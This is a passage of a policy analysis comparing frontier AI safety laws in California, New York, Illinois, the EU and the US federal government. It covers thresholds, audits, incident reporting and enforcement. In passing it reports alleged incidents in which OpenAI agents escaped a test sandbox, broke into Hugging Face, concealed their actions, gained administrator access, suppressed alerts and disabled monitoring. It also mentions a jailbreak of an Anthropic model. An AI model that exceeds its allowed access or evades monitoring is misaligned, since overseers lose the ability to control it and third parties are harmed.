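The main duty changed most between SB 1047 and SB 53. Suppose a company decides to add safeguards only once its model can design a dangerous virus unaided, rather than at the earlier point when it can help a novice make a known one. The attorney general could have argued under SB 1047 that this was unreasonable, but SB 53 allows it as long as the company publishes the threshold and keeps to it. The company may also weaken its framework later if it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains why.

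SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because large developers must send the state a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential, but they give officials some information about systems that the public has never seen.

The penalties are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as one. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause mentions only large developers. The whistleblower rules are also narrow. An engineer who noticed a danger outside their own job would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

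Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Two states have since followed it closely.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that it applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. These companies could not release a model that they judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damages.

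Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but had already agreed with legislators to change it. Governors of New York often sign bills in return for a promise of later amendments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her signing memorandum, in which she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

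The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article that Hochul had signed in December and replaced it with one written mostly in California's words. The new article dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, and the revenue test became the same as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Hochul's memorandum was a better guide to the final law than the statute she signed in December, because a company that prepared for that statute would have prepared for rules that never took effect.

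New York kept some differences from California's law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase that California's law does not use. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. Davis Wright Tremaine says the department has broad authority to make and enforce rules. That could matter more than the other two differences, because officials could make some duties more specific without a new statute. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the state's official listing of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

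### Illinois's SB 315 and SB 3444

Illinois was the third state to legislate. Its Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026 and the General Assembly finished passing it on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) record in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. He said Congress and the president should pass something similar but had "so far been unwilling", according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

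SB 315 is law, but none of it applies until 2027. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement and help pay to administer the law from 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Developers must report incidents to the state within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The definitions and thresholds closely follow those of California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states set the threshold at 10^26 operations.

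The annual audit is the main addition, and Illinois is the first state to require one. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

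The Illinois audit checks only whether a developer complies with its published framework. State officials have a right only to a version with the developer's redactions, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general demand the unredacted report. If a company redacted the most worrying finding as a trade secret, officials might never learn of it from the audit. The audit is still useful, because at present nobody outside a company routinely checks its compliance.

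A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, has a similar name but a very different purpose. As introduced, it would protect developers from liability for critical harms, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from a model's unsupervised criminal conduct. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report and follow the protocol before releasing the model. The protection would not cover harm the developer caused intentionally or recklessly.

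If a developer carelessly overlooked a flaw and its model then helped a terrorist kill 200 people, SB 3444 would shield the developer from liability to the victims' families, provided it had published the required documents. SB 315 gives families no new right to sue, but it leaves companies' duties under other laws in place, so an ordinary negligence claim would remain possible. Both bills require developers to publish similar documents. SB 315 penalizes developers that fail to publish them, while SB 3444 gives those that do immunity from the largest claims they are likely to face.

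### The first year of SB 53

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the only one of the three already in force. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law but kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that Anthropic will write one submission for the law and another "for real".

He is right that there are two documents, but this alone does not show that the legal one is weak. Anthropic says its voluntary policy can go beyond what the law requires. Still, SB 53 gives every company a reason to separate them, because a company can be fined for breaking its statutory framework, while breaking a promise made only in a voluntary policy is not in itself a violation. Lawyers will therefore want to keep the framework cautious and put any ambitious promises elsewhere. SB 53 also prohibits materially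 misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, which limits this tactic somewhat.

The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rules can also interpret them itself, but an annual audit like the one in Illinois would have someone outside the company assess whether it had followed them.

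The number of incident reports made under SB 53 so far is not public. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and California's Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary, with the companies' names removed, no earlier than January 2027.

The law apparently missed the Hugging Face break-in, which California said did not meet the reporting threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that companies have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the statute has a fourth category, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The exception in that category covers tests designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI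 was testing its models' ability to hack. It could be argued that the company had to report the break-in, if the agents' concealment counted as deception and the increase in risk was large enough.

SB 1047 would probably have covered it more clearly. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, provided that either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, assuming the prototype had crossed the bill's thresholds for compute and cost.

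Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong. He said he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful bill "that he would sign", but did not consider the work finished. Getting Newsom's signature required a major concession on incident reporting, at least, because officials would want to hear about a near miss before a disaster.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta called the July attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

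The complaint goes well beyond Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also alleges agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. He cites the company's October disclosure that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this outside a test, it would fit SB 53's fourth category better than the July break-in does.

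Even so, both of Bonta's claims rest on older law. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community. SB 53 could still play a part, because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of almost any other law. But Bonta could have brought both claims even if SB 53 had never passed.

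OpenAI denies that it has been careless. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and deal with misaligned behaviour since July. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The suit gives some support to those who think existing law is enough. California did not need a frontier AI statute to sue OpenAI, and a judge could order the company to change how it tests models, which SB 53 does not clearly allow. But public nuisance is an uncertain basis for such a suit. Several California cities and counties used it successfully against lead paint makers, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, but in 2021 a judge in the state rejected similar claims against opioid manufacturers.

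The fines depend on how the court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. That would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if each of the 80 reported losses of control counted as one violation, but over $42 million if each of the more than 17,000 automated actions in the Hugging Face attack counted. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but it may be hard to show that OpenAI profited from a failed test.

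Existing law also works slowly and requires evidence that the state may not have. Bonta sued four months after the attack, relying heavily on what OpenAI had chosen to publish or had told his office during the investigation. He says the company still has not answered detailed questions. A statute with a broad reporting duty would have given officials some of those facts within days. Pusateri complained that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. A judgment against OpenAI would not directly bind the other laboratories, but a statute would.

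## The European Union: binding duties and the pressure to delay them

The European Union had a frontier AI law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but its officials could not enforce it until 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI said that the agents were its own. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mostly regulates how people use AI, for example in hiring or policing. One chapter regulates the developers of general-purpose models and puts extra duties on those with the most powerful ones. The chapter applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including American and Chinese ones.

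### Models "with systemic risk"

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

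The heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the three American state laws, so the Act can cover models that those laws do not. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents national governments) objects. California's legislators refused to give their officials a similar power.

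A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not belong in the group. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are equivalent to those of models above it. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The Act's criteria for designation include test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

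Unlike the American laws, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Its explanatory text, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, gives major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which go well beyond catastrophic risk.

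Developers of these models have four main duties:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

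The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that this would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how many tests a developer should run or how much risk is too much. Thirteen independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in such details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

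A developer that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with limits it set in advance, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

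The developer also sends the AI Office a report, normally before release, explaining why it considers the risk acceptable. Outside evaluators must test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified.

As in California, the company sets its own limits. But European officials can read the full reasoning behind a release, while California officials receive only summaries of risks from internal use. The AI Office can therefore notice and challenge a lenient limit more easily.

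The Code also sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model is involved in serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach counts even if nobody is hurt, so the Code covers an event like the Hugging Face break-in more clearly than California's law does.

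The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). It objected to the copyright provisions, which it said went too far, rather than to the frontier safety rules.

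Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the Code went far beyond the Act, Euronews (2025) reported. But Meta must still obey the Act. The text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* requires a developer that does not follow an approved code or a European standard to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing gives companies a known way to demonstrate compliance and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, more trust from officials, but it does not give them immunity.

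### The campaign for a pause

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply from different dates. The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. During that year the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, but it could not fine them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

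The Code had been due in May 2025, and its lateness helped those who wanted more time. In June, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. On 3 July more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year delay to both the general-purpose rules and the "high-risk" rules, which cover sensitive uses of AI. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered the next day that there would be no stopping the clock, no grace period and no pause.

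The general-purpose duties began on 2 August, as Regnier had said they would. He had also said the high-risk rules would start on time, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them.

Companies could have predicted some of this. The Commission cannot suspend a statute by itself, because Parliament and the Council have to amend it. In July 2025 they had no time to do so before August, but they had a year to change the high-risk rules. Those rules also relied on technical standards that did not exist yet. In June, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had declined to rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were late, and this hesitant remark predicted the outcome better than the firmer one that followed.

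British ministers could delay their promised bill simply by not introducing it, whereas the EU's rules have starting dates written into law and take effect unless legislators agree to stop them.

The official reason for the delay was that the standards and the national supervisory bodies were not ready, which was true. World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* notes that the EU's official journal had still not listed any of the standards by June 2026, but argues that the lack of readiness was not the only reason. It cites a Reuters report that the Commission had proposed the delay after objections from large technology companies.

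### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The delay became law through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. Despite the similar names, "high-risk" rules and "systemic risk" rules apply to different things. A system that screens job applicants can be high-risk even if the model inside it is small and harmless in other respects. A model with systemic risk has its own duties whether or not anyone uses it for hiring. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left the dates for frontier models alone:

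| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
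| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| New ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Omnibus did not change the 10^25 presumption, the four duties or the fines. It made one small change to the rules on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal force by approving it, and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

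The Omnibus, supposedly a deregulation, left frontier developers' duties unchanged and also gave their supervisor, the AI Office, more power. The office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, which would normally include a frontier company's own chatbot. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU, order access to the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company cooperates. These powers over finished systems add to the Act's older powers over the models themselves.

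Companies with high-risk systems were in a worse position, because the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the rules they postponed would have applied. A company that stopped preparing because of the November proposal risked being unprepared if the delay wasn't adopted in time, while one that kept preparing may have spent money earlier than it needed to. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned organisations not to mistake the amendments for a broad pause on AI regulation.

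### Enforcement since August 2026

On 31 July, two days before their powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents, according to The Financial Express. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

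Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these requests contained two separate sets of questions. The office asked 30-odd companies about copyright and their failure to publish summaries of their training data. It sent safety questions to some of the most advanced developers, without naming them, about security, testing by outsiders and how they monitor models after release. Early reports had made the requests sound like a sweeping response to the hacks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies had received them after incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

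The Commission's language became harsher in September. A spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). He also noted that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission is building secure facilities where it can test models itself, so it would rely less on what companies choose to disclose.

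Virkkunen told an AI summit in Dublin in October that the office had "started enforcing these rules". The office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 6 November the office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

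ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she gave the reason in Lisbon a few days later. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a shorter deadline would not have helped much without a duty to monitor agents closely, since a company can report only what it has noticed.

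The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. That was four months after OpenAI's disclosure and about a week after California sued.

In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By 6 December the Commission had announced no formal investigation into either company and had fined no one under these rules. If the decision slips to January, outsiders will struggle to tell why. Officials may need longer to read the replies, or they may be nervous about Donald Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American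 companies.

### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The Commission also faces a legal difficulty, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI's July test, which involved a prototype the company never meant to release, seems to fall under this exclusion.

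The Commission can answer that the Act also requires developers to assess risks arising from "the development" of a model with systemic risk. That requirement would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Under the Commission's guidelines, these duties apply throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

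This works best for a model that the company also sells or is preparing to sell in Europe. It is harder to apply to a prototype that never reaches any market, because the Act regulates companies as suppliers of models to Europeans. The Commission could partly avoid this problem by investigating how OpenAI manages risk across its commercial models and treating the July escape as evidence. But if a court read the exemption broadly, the duties would not cover a test like the one in July.

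### Whether the Act kept models out of Europe

Opponents often say that the Act has led companies to withhold their models from Europeans. FII Institute (2026) claims that the largest open-source developer held back European releases in 2024 and 2025 because of regulatory risk. It also cites a survey in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and Britain reported delayed launches. The survey is weak evidence against the AI Act because it combines the EU with Britain, which has no such law.

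The best evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, so critics are right that regulation has kept models out. But the main cause was data protection law, and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them.

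The best-known cases fit this pattern. In 2023 Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months after Britain and the United States, because Ireland's data protection regulator wanted more information about privacy. Meta, the developer in the FII Institute's example, had the highest rate of delays and non-releases in the study, about 26% of its releases in the EU. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. A month later it said it would withhold its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, but its specific dispute was over data protection. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still barred companies based in the EU from using its multimodal models directly.

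Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024, saying that the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, might force it to open its devices to rivals in ways that weakened security.

Anthropic delayed the web version of Claude 3 Opus in Europe for 71 days in the spring of 2024, when it was the highest-ranked model in the world. European developers could use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day, so the delay evidently had to do with the consumer service, not the model's dangers. The AI Act was not yet in force. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but did not release it in the EU or Britain until nearly three months later. The AI Act applied only in the EU, so it cannot explain the delay in Britain.

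Delays became rarer as August 2025 and August 2026 approached, which suggests that not many companies stayed away because they expected the AI Act to become a burden later. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public release in the EU. However, the Act's duties applied for only ten months of the period the study covers, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. A large fine, or an order to withdraw a model, could change companies' decisions.

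In 2026 the main obstacle came from Washington. US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model as well as Mythos. Alexander Pröll, the Austrian state secretary for digitalisation, complained that the EU had been cut off from the newest technology "overnight". The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* reports that he proposed persuading Anthropic to move its headquarters to the EU. The article describes the idea as unrealistic, but Pröll listed legal certainty among Europe's attractions.

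## The US federal government: executive orders, pre-emption and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, the US administration's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. The same administration had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI. It wanted pre-emption, in which a federal rule displaces state laws on the same matter. In 2025 the White House supported a clause in a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing those laws with federal rules. The Senate removed the clause that July by 99 votes to 1.

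Donald Trump then tried to act without Congress, signing an executive order called *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025. He has directed agencies to challenge state laws that he says impede AI development, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law, so he had to rely largely on the courts. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). But that law deals with discrimination by algorithms, not catastrophic risk, and a developer in California still had to comply with SB 53.

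Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that federal officials spent months dismissing AI's risks to national security and engaged with the subject mainly by trying to pre-empt state safety laws. They became less dismissive after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by May they had drafted an order on reviewing new models before release.

### The June order and the export controls

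Trump was due to sign that order on 21 May but pulled out, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a milder version on 2 June. It gives the government up to 30 days with some models before their public release, down from up to 90 in the May draft, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*.

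The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs officials to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" offer a model for up to 30 days of review before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer that declines faces no penalty. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

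Two days later Baroness Alexander told the House of Lords that the order was "compelling new AI frontier models to be submitted for review". She asked whether British ministers would make testing mandatory "as the US has now done", according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). In the same debate, Lord Taylor of Warwick correctly described the American scheme as voluntary, but he confused it with a clearing house the order set up to coordinate fixes for software flaws. Baroness Alexander's mistake mattered more because she cited the order as a precedent for a British law. Both peers could have checked the order, since the White House had published it and it is only a few pages long.

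Within about two weeks, however, the administration was acting more as Baroness Alexander had described. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 voluntarily. Dario Amodei refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing the models, and the government imposed export controls. Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it cut off public access to both models everywhere.

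The Commerce Department let about 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, but it reserved the right to reconsider. At officials' request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the White House had vetted. Dean Ball, who was the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

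The order therefore accurately described what the law required, but it was a poor guide to what the government would do. A developer could decline a review without breaking any rule, but officials had other powers they could use against it, and they used one in June.

### "Looking at controls", then a "hoax"

In July Trump said he was "looking at controls". *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports that officials were negotiating voluntary standards with the companies and considering an independent watchdog for AI models. The watchdog would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. By the end of the month the White House had reportedly shown developers its draft standards, but it had not published them.

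Trump sounded quite different on 14 September. Amodei had called for slower development two days earlier, and the heads of several rival companies had agreed with him. Trump asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

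Yet later that month Trump's officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until the American government had reviewed them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Congress had passed no law requiring such audits. Trump's statements suggested there would be controls in July and none in September, but his officials kept supervising new models throughout, so their actions were a better guide than his statements.

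Even companies that disliked regulation had reason to dislike this arrangement. Under a statute, they would know in advance what they had to do and could appeal. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, used the export controls to argue for a statute, complaining that "appointees in Washington" were deciding who could have the newest models.

### Why the first bill was only a draft

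Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte had released their Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order. They invited workers, researchers, companies and state leaders to comment, and wrote in an article that the draft "isn't a final product" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

The sponsors had good reason to test opinion first. The draft ran to 269 pages and covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models. It would also pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already caused Trahan trouble, according to Roll Call (2026). Publishing a draft let the sponsors find out who would accept that clause, and on what terms, before asking anyone to vote for it.

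Two large technology trade associations supported the draft. Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it a "disastrous proposal". The AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, criticised the pre-emption clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, said in a statement carried by ArcaMax that the bill would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". Ted Lieu, who had led a House task force on AI with Obernolte, and other Democrats said the draft could not be the basis for productive dialogue.

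Bullock considered the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its pre-emption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good as written. He wanted Congress to fix it rather than abandon it.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, took up part of that advice. The 74-page bill deals only with frontier models. Its pre-emption is narrower than that of the draft, which would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The bill would displace only state rules on three subjects, all connected with catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But the sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, which makes the pre-emption permanent.

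### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

The House text sorts companies into three tiers and adds duties at each tier. The dollar figures cover a company and its affiliates over the previous three years.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
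| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI | Also publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government; have a yearly compliance audit; send regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on developing AI | Also retain a licensed independent verification organisation |

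The June draft had a single threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue. The sponsors then added a spending test, which brought in companies that raise and spend a lot of money before they sell much. But a company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier and would not need a framework or an audit.

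A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The official would have to consider improvements in efficiency, which are the reason the compute threshold may need to come down. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the bill had been law, the Under Secretary could not have lowered the compute threshold to cover those models. The bill could have allowed changes in both directions and relied on the spending tests to exempt small companies, if the aim was to protect them from a zealous regulator.

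### Frameworks and audits

A large developer would have a year from enactment to publish its safety framework. It would have to explain how it sets danger levels, tests models against them, guards model weights, responds to incidents, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. After any significant change to the framework, the developer would have 30 days to publish its reasons.

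The bill differs from California's law mainly in requiring the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements within 180 days and review them every year. The Under Secretary could therefore rule out a lax danger level that California would accept, though the bill does not specify how strict the minimum should be.

The yearly compliance audit is similar to the one in Illinois, and any competent outsider without a financial interest in the company could do it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, stresses that this auditor would not need a federal licence. The bill is unclear about whether officials would see the full audit report. One clause gives them the report with the developer's redactions, but another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. If the second clause prevails, federal officials would learn more than officials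 in Illinois will.

Very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation. To get a licence, the organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The developer and the Under Secretary would receive the report at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the organisation another seven to judge whether that response was adequate.

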